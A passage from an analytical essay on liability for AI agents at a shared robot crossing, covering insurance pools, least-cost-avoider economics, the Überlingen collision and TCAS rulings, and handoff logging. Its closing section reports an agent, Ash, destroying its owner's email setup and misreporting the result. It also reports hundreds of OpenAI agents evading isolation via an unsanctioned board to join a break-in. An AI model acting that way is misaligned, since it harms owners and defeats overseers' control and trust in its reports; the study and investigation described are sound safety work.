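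Insurance for agents is harder to price than car insurance because there is little data on the harm agents cause. Haykel suggests a federal program for reporting incidents, and trial schemes in narrow areas, such as unauthorised payments. Nuclear insurers have had the same problem for over sixty years and still set premiums largely by judgment. To compensate, they put about three-quarters of each premium in a reserve and return part of it ten years later, with the amount depending on the whole industry's claims. They returned 92% of the reserve from 2008 premiums but only about 22% of the reserve from 1989. A pool for agents could charge too much at first and refund the excess. Many start-ups would struggle to wait ten years for a refund, so a shorter period would make more sense.

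Caps are the most troubling part of the model. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American liability limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because nuclear companies do not have to insure against the worst accidents they could cause. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) replies that without the Price-Anderson Act, compensation would be slower, less predictable and perhaps inadequate. Its members benefit from the Act, but victims can indeed recover less from a bankrupt company with unlimited liability than from a capped fund.

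Suppose a city sets up a pool for its robot crossings, with a $500,000 insurance policy and a levy of up to $10,000 on each of 200 operators. The pool can pay up to $2.5 million per event. If a faulty update to the slot software injures ten people in one morning, with losses of $1 million each, each person receives $250,000. That is a poor result, but probably better than splitting the slot service's own $250,000 among the ten.

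The case for a pool at the crossing is much stronger than the case for capping what victims receive. Congress capped nuclear liability because one accident could cost more than any company could pay, whereas liability insurers routinely handle $1 million injuries. A cap is easier to defend for something like an identity registry, where one error could affect millions of agents at once. Even there, the legislature could limit what each company pays and have the government cover the rest.

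### The crossing with a fund

In each of the three cases, the city's pool pays the pedestrian the full $1 million, with $500,000 from the insurer and $2,500 from each of the 200 operators. The pedestrian has to prove the injury and the amount of the loss, but not who was careless.

In case 1, where the service grants the same slot twice, it is hard to decide whether the pool should then seek reimbursement from the slot service. Demanding the service's $600,000 share may shut down the infrastructure the pool was meant to protect, but demanding nothing gives the service less reason to fix its software. A reasonable compromise would be for the service to pay a fixed contribution, say $50,000, and a higher premium. The pool would recover the full share only if the service had known about the bug and ignored it.

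In case 2, Firm B's agent enters without a slot, so the pool should try to recover the whole $1 million from Firm B. If that closes the reckless delivery firm, everyone else can still use the crossing. If Firm B has no money, the other operators bear the loss, but each loses a few thousand dollars. A rule that made Firm A pay first could cost it the full $1 million.

A fund helps most in case 3, where the standard has no rule on when a slot expires and perhaps nobody was careless. Under negligence law the pedestrian might get nothing. But with a fund, the missing rule may never be added, because each operator pays only $2,500 and the standards body pays nothing. The pool's insurer has more at stake, having just paid $500,000, and it could refuse to renew the policy until the standard specifies when a slot expires.

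## Who can prevent the harm at least cost

An insurance pool can pay the pedestrian in full without making the crossing any safer. Supporters of the other rules also want liability to make companies more careful, but they disagree about which company should be liable. Economists who study accident law approach this question by comparing what each party would have to spend to prevent the harm.

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, argued in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* that accident law should mainly reduce the sum of two things: the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, criticises much of the book but accepts this as a useful place to start. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, writes the aim as a formula. When two companies can both affect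 the risk, the best outcome is the one that minimises

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *p*(*x*₁, *x*₂) × *h*

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are what the two companies spend on care, *h* is the loss from an accident, and *p* is the probability of an accident, which falls as either company spends more.

### Two possible checks

Suppose each collision at the crossing causes a $1 million loss. The slot service can spend $10,000 a year to confirm that the crossing is clear before it grants a slot. The operators, treated here as a single company, can spend $15,000 a year to make their robots stop and look before they enter. These made-up figures show how the choice of rule can change what companies do.

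| Who checks | Yearly cost of checks | Yearly accident risk | Average yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Service only | $10,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Operators only | $15,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Both | $25,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $35,000 |

The cheapest outcome is for the service alone to check. If the operators checked too, they would spend another $15,000 a year to prevent $10,000 of harm. This assumes that $1 million covers everything the pedestrian loses, including pain. If the loss were $2 million, both checks would be worth having.

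Calabresi calls the party that should bear the loss the "cheapest cost avoider", though many later writers say "least-cost avoider". Here that party is the slot service. Shavell notes that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident entirely on its own, in which case only the one that can do so at lower cost should take precautions. Neither check at the crossing can prevent every accident, so it also matters whether the second check is worth adding to the first.

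Who can prevent the harm at least cost also depends on what went wrong. In case 2, where Firm B's agent ignores a refusal, a more careful slot service would achieve little, but Firm B could prevent the collision by fixing its agent. In case 3, where the standard has no rule on when a slot expires, the cheapest precaution may be for the people who write the standard to spend a few days adding one.

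### Sharing the loss can make both sides careless

Suppose the pedestrian always receives full payment and the companies split the cost in fixed shares. If the service's share is zero, the operators bear the whole loss. They spend $15,000 on their check because it saves them $20,000. The service does nothing, and the total cost is $45,000.

If a legislature made the service bear 30% of the harm because that seemed fairer, neither the service nor the operators would check. The service's check would still prevent $30,000 of harm a year, but it would save the service only $9,000, so the service wouldn't spend $10,000 on it. The operators' check would now save them $14,000, so they wouldn't spend $15,000 on it. The total would rise to $50,000, the worst result in the table.

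Once the service's share exceeds one third, checking saves it more than $10,000 a year, so it starts checking. The operators don't check, because their own check could then save them at most $10,000. The total falls to $30,000.

The economist Bengt Holmström studied the general problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If the members of a team divide everything they produce, each receives only part of the benefit of working harder, so each works too little. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) gives the example of inventors developing a product together. Holmström's solution is a "budget-breaker", an outsider such as a venture capitalist who sets rewards and penalties that don't have to add up to what the team produced.

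The same problem arises when companies divide a loss, and sometimes no division solves it. Suppose the operators' check costs only $6,000, so both checks are worth having at a total cost of $26,000. If the operators are checking, the service will also check only if it bears at least half the loss. If the service is checking, the operators will also check only if they bear at least 60%. Because those shares add up to 110%, no division of the loss will lead both to check.

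A budget-breaker could charge each side the full $1 million after a collision, give $1 million to the pedestrian and keep the rest. Both sides would then check. But the companies would also have a reason to hide the accident, since together they could save $1 million by settling with the pedestrian and not reporting it. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that when team members dislike risk, a contract that punishes all but one of them after a bad result can sometimes work without a budget-breaker. But a court could hardly excuse one careless company to deter the others.

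A negligence rule is more practical. Suppose the service pays only if it was careless, and courts treat skipping the $10,000 check as careless. The service will run the check, because otherwise it could owe the full $1 million after a collision. The operators pay for any collision that happens despite the check. That remaining 2% risk costs them $20,000 a year on average, so the total, including the check, is $30,000.

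This rule also works when the operators' check costs $6,000. The service checks to avoid liability, and the operators, who bear all the remaining loss, spend $6,000 to save $10,000. No fixed split of the loss could get both sides to check. Shavell explains that a negligence rule can, because a company that skips its precautions while everyone else is careful faces the whole loss, not just a share of it. If the operators were also liable only for carelessness, both sides would still check, but the pedestrian would bear the cost of accidents that happen despite everyone's care.

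### Could the companies bargain their way out?

The companies can bargain around a bad liability rule. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and eat the crops. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 not to keep it, so the rancher gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he weighs $3 against the value of the extra meat, so the herd is the same size.

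This reasoning applies well to the 30% rule at the crossing. Checking would cost the service only $1,000 more than it saves, and would save the operators $21,000 a year. If the operators paid the service $5,000 to check, both would gain. Even if the service bore none of the loss, the operators would save $25,000 by dropping their own check and relying on the service's, so they could easily cover the $10,000 that the service's check costs.

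Coase recognized that bargaining is costly, because the parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. With 200 operators, each would prefer to let the other 199 pay for the service's check. Charging everyone who uses the crossing a slightly higher fee would solve that, but the operators would still need a way to confirm that the service was running the check it had sold them. Pedestrians are in a worse position, because nobody knows which of them will be hit, so nobody can negotiate for that person beforehand. If the law let the whole loss fall on pedestrians, neither company would have a reason to check, and a private deal would be unlikely to change that.

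Bargaining can also undo a good liability rule. If the service's contract requires the operators to reimburse it for every judgment, a term drone traffic providers may be able to impose, the service ends up paying nothing, whatever the court decided. The operators would then do the checking themselves, and the total cost would return to $45,000, unless they could pay the service to check instead.

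Coase also argues that harm is reciprocal, because protecting one person harms somebody else. A rule that kept robots off the crossing would protect pedestrians but delay deliveries to people waiting for medicines. Calabresi similarly asked why the law treats a collision between a car and a pedestrian as a cost of driving and not of walking. Posner thinks that question is not worth asking, and would ask only who was careless and whether the law should shift the loss. If the pedestrian did nothing wrong and could not have known which robot held a slot, both approaches favor holding the companies liable.

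### Choosing a rule without knowing the costs

A city writing rules for its crossings won't have the table. It probably doesn't know what the service's check would cost or how many collisions it would prevent, and the service has a reason to exaggerate the first number. Calabresi (2005), in *Neologisms Revisited*, lists four ways to reduce the total cost, starting with the one that requires the most knowledge:

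- forbid the dangerous conduct and punish it;
- make a party pay if it was at fault;
- put the loss on whoever can best decide whether a precaution is worthwhile;
- put the loss on the "best briber", the party best able to find that decision-maker and pay it to act.

Calabresi writes that each approach can work as well as the others in theory, and that which one works best in practice is an empirical question. He admits that his 1970 book dismissed fault too quickly, but he still doubts that fault works well, because courts often find people negligent. If companies could judge the costs correctly in advance, they would always take the precautions a court would demand, and courts would never find negligence.

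The slot service is a plausible best briber because it has a contract with every operator and could offer lower fees to firms whose robots stop and look. A large delivery company might also fill this role, but the operators as a group are a poor choice when most of them are small.

### A service that can't pay

The calculations so far assume that a liable company pays what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that a company that can't pay in full takes too little care, and may also take part in a dangerous activity it should have avoided. A company with $30,000 that may owe $100,000 treats the debt as if it were $30,000, because that is the most it can lose.

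Suppose the slot service is strictly liable for the full $1 million but has only $250,000. Its check would lower the accident risk by three percentage points, which saves the service only $7,500 a year, so it won't spend $10,000 on the check. Strict liability therefore gives this service less reason to be careful than a 50% share would give a service with enough money to pay it.

Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence, because a careful company avoids liability altogether. If the same service, with the same $250,000, were liable only for carelessness, it would expect to lose $12,500 a year by skipping the check. Checking would cost it only $10,000, so it would check. In this illustration, negligence gives a service a financial reason to check if it has more than $200,000, while strict liability does so only above about $333,000. A service with $50,000 would skip the check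 under either rule.

Insurance is the obvious remedy, but a company with little money has good reason not to buy it. If the service with $250,000 bought $1 million of cover, three quarters of its premium would pay for losses it couldn't have paid itself. A legislature can make cover compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that while this tends to improve care when insurers can see what precautions a company takes, it can weaken care when they can't. An insurer that could confirm whether the service ran its check might charge $20,000 a year with the check and $50,000 without it, so the service would run it. An insurer that couldn't confirm this would charge the same either way, so the service would skip the check and save the $10,000 it costs.

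In his survey, Shavell suggests also holding a second party liable if it has some control over the first, as a large contractor can be held liable for a small subcontractor. If a city chose the slot service and can inspect it, the city could be liable for any damages the service fails to pay. The city would then have a reason to demand the check before anyone gets hurt.

### When liability closes the service

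Carriers, standards writers and nuclear suppliers argue that liability can drive useful companies out of the market. That would matter at the crossing if robots were more dangerous without the slot service.

Suppose the service has $25,000 a year left after its other expenses to pay for the check and any liability. If it bears half of each loss, it pays $10,000 for the check and an average of $10,000 a year for accidents, and keeps $5,000. Under full strict liability, its average accident costs rise to $20,000, so it loses $5,000 a year and closes. The robots then have to coordinate the crossing themselves, and a rule meant to protect pedestrians ends up raising the yearly risk of an accident from 2% to 10%, and the average harm from $20,000 to $100,000 a year.

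| Service's share of the loss | What the service does | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Stays open, doesn't check | $50,000 |
| 50% | Stays open, checks | $20,000 |
| 75% | Breaks even, checks | $20,000 |
| 100% | Closes | $100,000 |

Shavell's account of causation helps explain why full strict liability fails here. Strict liability leads companies to do the right amount of a risky activity if they pay only for the harm it adds, compared with not doing it. A careful slot service lowers the risk from 10% to 2%, so on average it adds no harm. If it has to pay for every remaining accident and gets no credit for the ones it prevents, it has too little reason to stay in business. This is a reason to make the service liable for carelessness, such as granting the same slot twice, but not for every collision on the crossing.

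The service could avoid closure by charging more. It needs another $5,000 a year, or $25 from each of 200 operators. Operators should be willing to pay that if they would otherwise have to pay for collisions themselves. The argument for protecting a service from liability is weak when it can set its own fees. It is much stronger when a city caps the fee or when the infrastructure is free, like the MCP registry. Even then, a $5,000 annual subsidy would keep the service open without removing its reason to be careful.

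The threat is also less convincing from a company with few assets. Under full strict liability, a service with only $250,000 could stay open by skipping the check, expecting to lose $12,500 a year and keeping the other $12,500. The rule would then drive out only the well-funded service, which is the opposite of its purpose. Compulsory insurance would prevent this, but if the cover had to match full strict liability, the check and the premium would together cost $30,000 and close the poorer service too. Insuring a 50% share would cut the total to $20,000, which either service could afford.

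### What would change the result

Treating the operators as one company may overstate how careful they are. If 200 firms split the $15,000 cost of checking equally, each pays $75 to prevent about $100 of harm a year. But a collision involves two firms. If they share the loss equally, a firm that spends $75 on checking saves itself only $50, and the other $50 is saved by the competitor it would have hit. It is therefore quite possible that no firm checks, even when the operators bear the entire loss.

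Courts also make mistakes. Shavell shows that when a company can't be sure a court will recognise its care, it may take more care than is worthwhile. If a service that ran its check still had a 10% chance of losing in court after each collision, it would expect to pay $2,000 a year for accidents that were not its fault and might spend nearly that much on extra paperwork. If a court demanded too much by deciding after an accident that the operators should have checked as well, they would start spending $15,000 a year to prevent $10,000 of harm, and the total cost would rise from $30,000 to $35,000.

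Shavell cites estimates suggesting that lawsuits in the United States cost lawyers, courts and litigants a combined dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If a $1 million injury costs another $1 million to litigate, each collision costs $2 million. The total cost would then be $50,000 with the service's check alone and $45,000 with both checks. Cheaper ways of settling claims would therefore save legal fees and also change how much care is worth taking.

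How often operators send agents through the shared service also matters. In an earlier article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell argued that under a negligence rule even careful firms engage in too much risky activity. This favours strict liability for the operators, even if the service is liable only for negligence.

### Do companies respond to liability?

Posner cites a small but growing set of studies finding that negligence law reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly because careless drivers pay higher insurance premiums. This is reasonable evidence that liability changes behaviour, but the evidence that strict liability works better than negligence is weaker. Calabresi claimed that workplace accidents fell enormously when employers began paying for injuries regardless of fault. Posner replies that it is unclear whether the change had any systematic effect, and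 that it may even have increased injuries by making workers less careful.

Drivers and employers are imperfect comparisons for shared infrastructure, because a driver who gives up driving usually makes the road safer, while a slot service that closes may make the crossing more dangerous. The nuclear suppliers' warnings to Congress and the pool institute's bankruptcy suggest that closure is a real risk, but they don't show how much liability a typical service could bear. A city could learn more from a slot service's accounts, since a 100% share would close a service with $25,000 a year to spare, but one with $250,000 could easily afford it.

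## Whether following a safety system excuses the operator

Suppose a slot service grants Firm A's agent a crossing while the camera on Firm A's robot shows another robot already on it. If Firm A's robot goes ahead and injures someone, the firm will argue that it was following the safety system. Courts have heard similar arguments about pilots, who take instructions from both ground controllers and a cockpit device.

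### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner of Russia's Bashkirian Airlines and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying for DHL were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Germany had left air traffic control in that area to Skyguide, a Swiss company. Skyguide's only working controller was watching two screens, while the phone system and a collision-warning program were down for maintenance.

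Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. When two aircraft converge, their TCAS units exchange signals and issue coordinated instructions, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

1. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before impact, according to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*.
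2. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed.
3. The controller repeated the instruction to descend 14 seconds after first giving it, as AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports. The Tupolev's crew acknowledged it and kept descending.
4. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board, including 52 children.

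The Tupolev's crew never told the controller about their TCAS instruction. The Boeing's crew reported their descent, and they were the only people involved whom the investigators did not criticise in their final report, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. They acted correctly but still died, because the manoeuvre also depended on the other crew following its own TCAS instruction.

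### Which instruction came first

The German investigators wrote that the only response TCAS allowed to a resolution advisory was to follow it, even against a controller's instructions (quoted in FlightGlobal). European airlines trained their crews to put TCAS first, but the Tupolev's pilot was following Russian procedures when he obeyed the controller, as the aviation journalist David Learmount reported during the inquiry, and Russia did not require TCAS at all.

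The pilot's guide for TCAS made matters worse by calling the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller comes first, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Eleven days after the crash, Japan published its report on a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft and asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, for a clear rule. ICAO adopted one in November 2003, and resolution advisories now take precedence over a controller's instructions. A crew that followed the controller instead of TCAS today, as the Tupolev's crew did, would have a much weaker excuse.

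### What the courts decided

Bashkirian sued Germany for the loss of its aircraft. On 27 July 2006, a court in Konstanz held Germany liable because it had never validly transferred the "sovereign task of securing air space" to Switzerland (DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006)). Germany therefore couldn't pass the liability on to Skyguide, Business Recorder reported. The ruling depended much more on who had authority over the airspace than on the conflict between the two instructions. It is a limited precedent because Germany appealed and the parties settled in 2013 before a higher court decided the legal question.

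In Switzerland, prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent homicide. The controller was not among them, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash had killed him in 2004. In September 2007, the district court in Bülach gave three managers suspended one-year prison sentences and a fourth employee a suspended fine, and acquitted the other four. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) explains that the convicted employees had known about safety problems and had a chance to fix them. The court thus mainly blamed the people who had decided how the night shift would run.

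The longest case was against the makers of TCAS. Relatives of 30 of the dead sued two American companies, Honeywell and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), first in New Jersey and then, after a judge there declined to hear the case, in Barcelona. Three Spanish courts reached three different results:

| Court | Who was at fault | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, first instance, March 2010 | Skyguide 60%, Tupolev's crew 20%, TCAS makers 20% | The pilot's guide did not clearly put TCAS first |
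| Barcelona, appeal, May 2012 | TCAS makers 100% | TCAS was the last barrier, and it failed |
| Supreme Court, January 2015 | TCAS makers 50%, Skyguide 50% | Each should have prevented the collision, and neither did |

The final judgment, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015), addresses several arguments that the parties at the crossing would also make. The makers argued that TCAS hadn't created any danger and at worst had been useless once other people created one. The court rejected this argument, compared TCAS to airbags and fire-protection systems, and held that a defect in a product meant to prevent harm makes the manufacturer liable when the harm occurs. A slot service that grants the same slot twice could not easily defend itself by arguing that the robots caused the collision.

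The makers defended TCAS's design more successfully. If one crew ignores its instruction, TCAS can reverse the other crew's. It did not do this at Überlingen, and engineers had been working since 2000 on a change that would have made reversals easier to trigger. But American regulators prescribed the software's logic and did not approve an improved version until April 2009. The court held that the makers weren't liable for a design they had no power to change, particularly since units from different manufacturers have to work together. This defence would protect a company whose slot software follows a mandatory standard, but it would be much less convincing for a voluntary standard like the one at the crossing, which left the company free to add a check.

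The makers remained liable for the unclear guide and for a manufacturing defect. The appeal court had found that the units processed altitude data too slowly and so missed the moment to reverse the Boeing's instruction. That finding is open to doubt, because the German investigators had concluded that the conditions for a reversal never arose. The Supreme Court let the finding stand because it does not normally reweigh evidence.

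The three courts also disagreed about the Tupolev's crew. The first blamed them in part. The appeal court cleared them, adopting the reasoning of the Swiss criminal judgments, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The controller seemed to have a full view of the traffic, and he gave a prompt, definite order before TCAS issued its own. He also reported another aircraft where the crew's TCAS display showed none, so they could reasonably have concluded that he had spotted a third aircraft that TCAS had missed. Obeying the wrong instruction was excusable because the controller seemed to have better information and no clear rule required the crew to ignore him.

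Another court had nevertheless already ordered the airline, Bashkirian, to compensate the families. The Tribunal Supremo saw no contradiction, since international rules make airlines strictly liable for passengers' deaths within certain limits. Under strict liability, an operator can owe compensation even when it is not at fault.

Dividing fault between Skyguide and the makers also affected how much the families received. For a typical victim, the appeal court had awarded $3 million, half from each maker. Arizona law, which applied to ACSS, allowed the Supreme Court to assign part of the fault to Skyguide even though nobody had sued it in this case, so ACSS's share fell from $1.5 million to $750,000. New Jersey law, which applied to Honeywell, did not allow this, so Honeywell's share stayed at $1.5 million. A family that had not settled could therefore collect twice as much from Honeywell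 as from ACSS, although both sold the same product with the same defects.

### Two people can be responsible for the same separation

Under American law, a pilot who follows a controller's instruction can still be liable. Pilots and controllers both owe duties of care, and carelessness by one doesn't release the other. The pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and can deviate from a controller's clearance in an emergency. Even while a controller is directing them, pilots must watch for and avoid other aircraft when the weather allows. After a Delta airliner crashed in a thunderstorm near Dallas in 1985, the airline blamed government staff for not passing on weather information. A federal court held the crew responsible for flying into a storm they could see, and cleared the government.

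The collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025 raises the same issue. An Army helicopter hit a regional jet that PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines, killing all 67 people aboard. When the controller asked whether the helicopter's crew could see the jet, they said they could and asked to keep themselves clear of it, and the controller agreed. The crew had probably not identified the right aircraft. The jet's TCAS gave a traffic warning about 20 seconds before impact, but it does not issue instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground.

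In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board put most of the blame on the system. It criticised the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and for failing to act on evidence of the danger. It also found that controllers relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, and that the helicopter's crew failed to do so.

The US government had already admitted liability in December 2025, in a lawsuit brought by a victim's family. It conceded that the controller had not followed an FAA procedure and that the Army pilots had failed to keep a proper lookout. Since it employed both, it had little to gain from arguing over which was more at fault. Both airlines asked the judge to dismiss the claims against them, and American argued that the families' only viable claim was against the government. The families alleged that the airlines knew the airspace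 was dangerous and did too little about it. The government's admission does not settle that dispute, because under concurrent duties the government's fault does not rule out fault by the airlines.

The Tupolev's crew had to choose between two instructions, whereas the helicopter's crew had agreed to keep clear of other traffic themselves. An operator that takes over this responsibility can't later rely on the service's general duty to watch the traffic, though the service may still be at fault for letting the operator take over.

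### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, a NASA study, consider what happens when software takes over the job of keeping aircraft apart. They use three definitions from the standards body ASTM:

- *authority* is the power to give orders or make decisions;
- *responsibility* is the obligation to carry out an assigned task;
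- *accountability* is the obligation to answer for what a responsible party did or failed to do.

They argue that a company can delegate authority and responsibility to a machine, but that accountability has to stay with people or organisations. Firm A can let its agent decide when to enter the crossing, but the firm has to explain the decision afterwards.

Lacher and colleagues expect operators to be accountable to the regulator for automated separation, including for choosing a competent service provider. The provider would be accountable to the operator under their contract, and also to the regulator if the regulator approves such services. The slot service could not then dismiss a double grant as a private matter between itself and its customers.

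They also separate accountability from *liability*, the legal obligation to pay for injury or damage, which they leave to the courts. In aviation, accountability mainly means finding out what went wrong so that it doesn't happen again. The distinction is useful, but it means their scheme can't determine how much of the pedestrian's $1 million each company owes. The scheme would help a court indirectly, because a judge who knows who had which job can more easily tell who failed to do it.

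Under ICAO's planning documents, every hazard must have a "predetermined separator", the party agreed in advance to keep the aircraft apart. This should be the airspace user unless safety or the design of the system calls for a separation service. The standard at the crossing could likewise name the slot service as the separator until a robot enters, and the robot's operator after that. Lacher and colleagues note that aviation tolerates some ambiguity about who is accountable because it has trusted procedures for investigating accidents. Robot crossings have no such procedures yet, so their standard needs to be clearer about accountability from the start.

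### An agent told that the way is clear

A slot gives Firm A's robot permission to enter, but the robot can wait a few seconds if something looks wrong. Obeying the slot service should therefore be a weaker excuse than obeying a TCAS instruction, which is an order that the other crew is relying on. If the robot's camera shows an obstacle, the robot should stop even if it has a slot, because the camera has newer information than the reservation list. EU drone rules similarly require operators to act on traffic information even on an authorised route.

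The reverse ranking makes sense for coordinated orders. Suppose two robots meet on the crossing, and the service orders Firm A's to back up and Firm B's to stay still. If each firm's agent overrides 5% of such orders, at least one robot will disobey in almost 10% of encounters. A law that punished Firm A for obeying would encourage more overrides and perhaps more collisions. A better rule would excuse an operator that obeys a coordinated order, unless its robot's sensors showed that the robot would hit someone by obeying.

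An agent's speed weakens its operator's excuse. The Tupolev's crew had less than a minute to reconcile conflicting instructions from a person and a machine. An agent can compare a grant with a camera image in a fraction of a second, and its developer had months to decide which should prevail. The important choice is made in the design, so a firm that let a grant override the camera could not plead confusion. But speed also makes it harder for a person to step in, since a faulty update could send bad grants to thousands of agents before anyone noticed.

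Aviation also has a treaty body that could settle the order of priority worldwide. Maintainers of agent protocols can publish a ranking, but they can't make every operator follow it. If Firm A puts the slot first and Firm B puts its sensors first, both firms may be acting reasonably and their robots may still collide, much as the Russian and European procedures conflicted in 2002. A city could require one ranking at its own crossings, though a robot that works in several cities might then need to follow several rankings.

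Claimants in the Überlingen case could also sue a state, whereas a private slot service may have little money and no government behind it. The Konstanz court's reasoning gives some support for making a city pay if it hands control of a public crossing to a contractor, but the ruling rested on Germany's constitution, and courts elsewhere may well not follow it.

In case 1, where the service grants the same slot twice, each firm can fairly say that it relied on the party that knew more about the reservations. That should excuse entering the crossing, but not continuing once its robot could see the other robot. In case 2, Firm A is in the same position as the Boeing's crew if it held a valid slot and had no time to react. Firm B ignored a refusal, so it cannot claim that it was following an instruction.

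Case 3 is closest to Überlingen, because both firms followed a reasonable reading of rules that left out the decisive point. The Spanish courts' treatment of the pilot's guide suggests that whoever wrote the unclear instructions should bear much of the blame. At the crossing, though, a standards body wrote them, and it has no product to sue over, so the pedestrian would have to prove negligence.

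## Whether anyone can prove which side failed

A court can divide fault among the slot service and the two delivery firms only if someone can show what each company's system did in the seconds before the collision. The pedestrian saw the robots collide, but the companies hold the records that could explain why, and each will want to interpret its own records in its favor. Even under strict liability, the company that pays needs evidence to recover money from the others.

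### What a record of a handoff has to contain

A *handoff* is the point at which one agent or service passes an instruction, a result or a permission to another. In case 1, where the service grants the same slot twice, each grant is a handoff. Firm A's record of its own handoff should answer five questions:

| Question | Firm A's record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The route-planning agent, version 4.2 | Whether the agent, an employee or an impostor sent the robot |
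| For whom? | Firm A | Whom the pedestrian can sue |
| What did it receive? | A grant for 10:02 to 10:03, with the slot service's digital signature | Whether the service gave permission |
| What did it do? | Sent robot 17 onto the crossing | Whether the agent stayed within its permission |
| In what order? | Grant arrived, camera showed a clear crossing, robot entered | Whether the agent checked before it acted |

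The hardest part is often proving whether an agent or a person acted, because many agents log in with a person's password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, warns that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every audit log. NIST, the US government's standards institute, wants each agent to have its own identifier, tied to the identity of whoever operates it.

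Srinivasan's proposed handoff record would identify the agent's developer. For the crossing, it would also need to include the order of events and the operator's name, since one developer may sell the same agent to hundreds of delivery firms. Srinivasan reports that companies typically log none of this when one agent deals with another.

The signature matters because the bug in case 1 could also corrupt the service's log. Suppose the software stores only one holder for each slot. When it grants the slot to Firm B, it overwrites Firm A's name, and the log shows a single, normal grant. The service could then accuse Firm A of inventing its grant. It can't credibly claim that if both firms hold signed grants for the same minute.

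### Three companies, three clocks

Signed grants would prove the service's mistake, but a court may also want to know which robot entered first. Suppose the court puts 60% of the fault on the service and 40% on the firm whose robot entered second, because that robot should have noticed the first. Firm A's log shows its robot entering at 10:02:04, and Firm B's log shows 10:02:06. By those times, Firm B owes $400,000 of the pedestrian's $1 million. But if Firm A's clock is three seconds slow, its robot actually entered at 10:02:07, and Firm A owes the $400,000, even though neither firm altered its log.

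The messages between the companies can expose the clock error, because a message can't arrive before it is sent. Suppose the service's log shows that it sent Firm A's grant at 10:01:50, and Firm A's log shows the grant arriving at 10:01:47. Firm A's clock must then be at least three seconds behind the service's. If messages in both directions show that Firm B's clock agrees closely with the service's, Firm B's robot entered first. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport set out the basic reasoning in 1978.

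It works only if the companies recorded the messages. Burgess (2026) notes in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that the order of events becomes more contentious when an agent draws on several sources of information. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warns that a log can be useless in an incident if its timestamps are unreliable or key details are missing, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. At a fixed place like the crossing, the city could avoid much of this trouble with one roadside sensor that times both robots by the same clock.

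### What investigators have managed to reconstruct

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how agents behave when many people can reach them. They gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands and edit their own files, including their instructions and memory. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The study was meant to find out what could go wrong, not to measure how often it would happen.

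In one case, a researcher asked someone else's agent, Ash, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its owner's local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner later found the email still in the online mailbox. An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence of what it did, so if Firm A's agent logs "crossing clear", the court should ask for the camera image.

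The researchers had a full record of the conversation with Ash but still could not settle who was to blame. They list five candidates: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software, and the company that trained the model. They add that responsibility is even harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI, produced far more evidence. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators could learn in six days at OpenAI. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and one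 came from the research group Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

The investigators could largely identify who acted. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action behind each, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could also describe the main sequence of events and the reasons agents gave for joining in.

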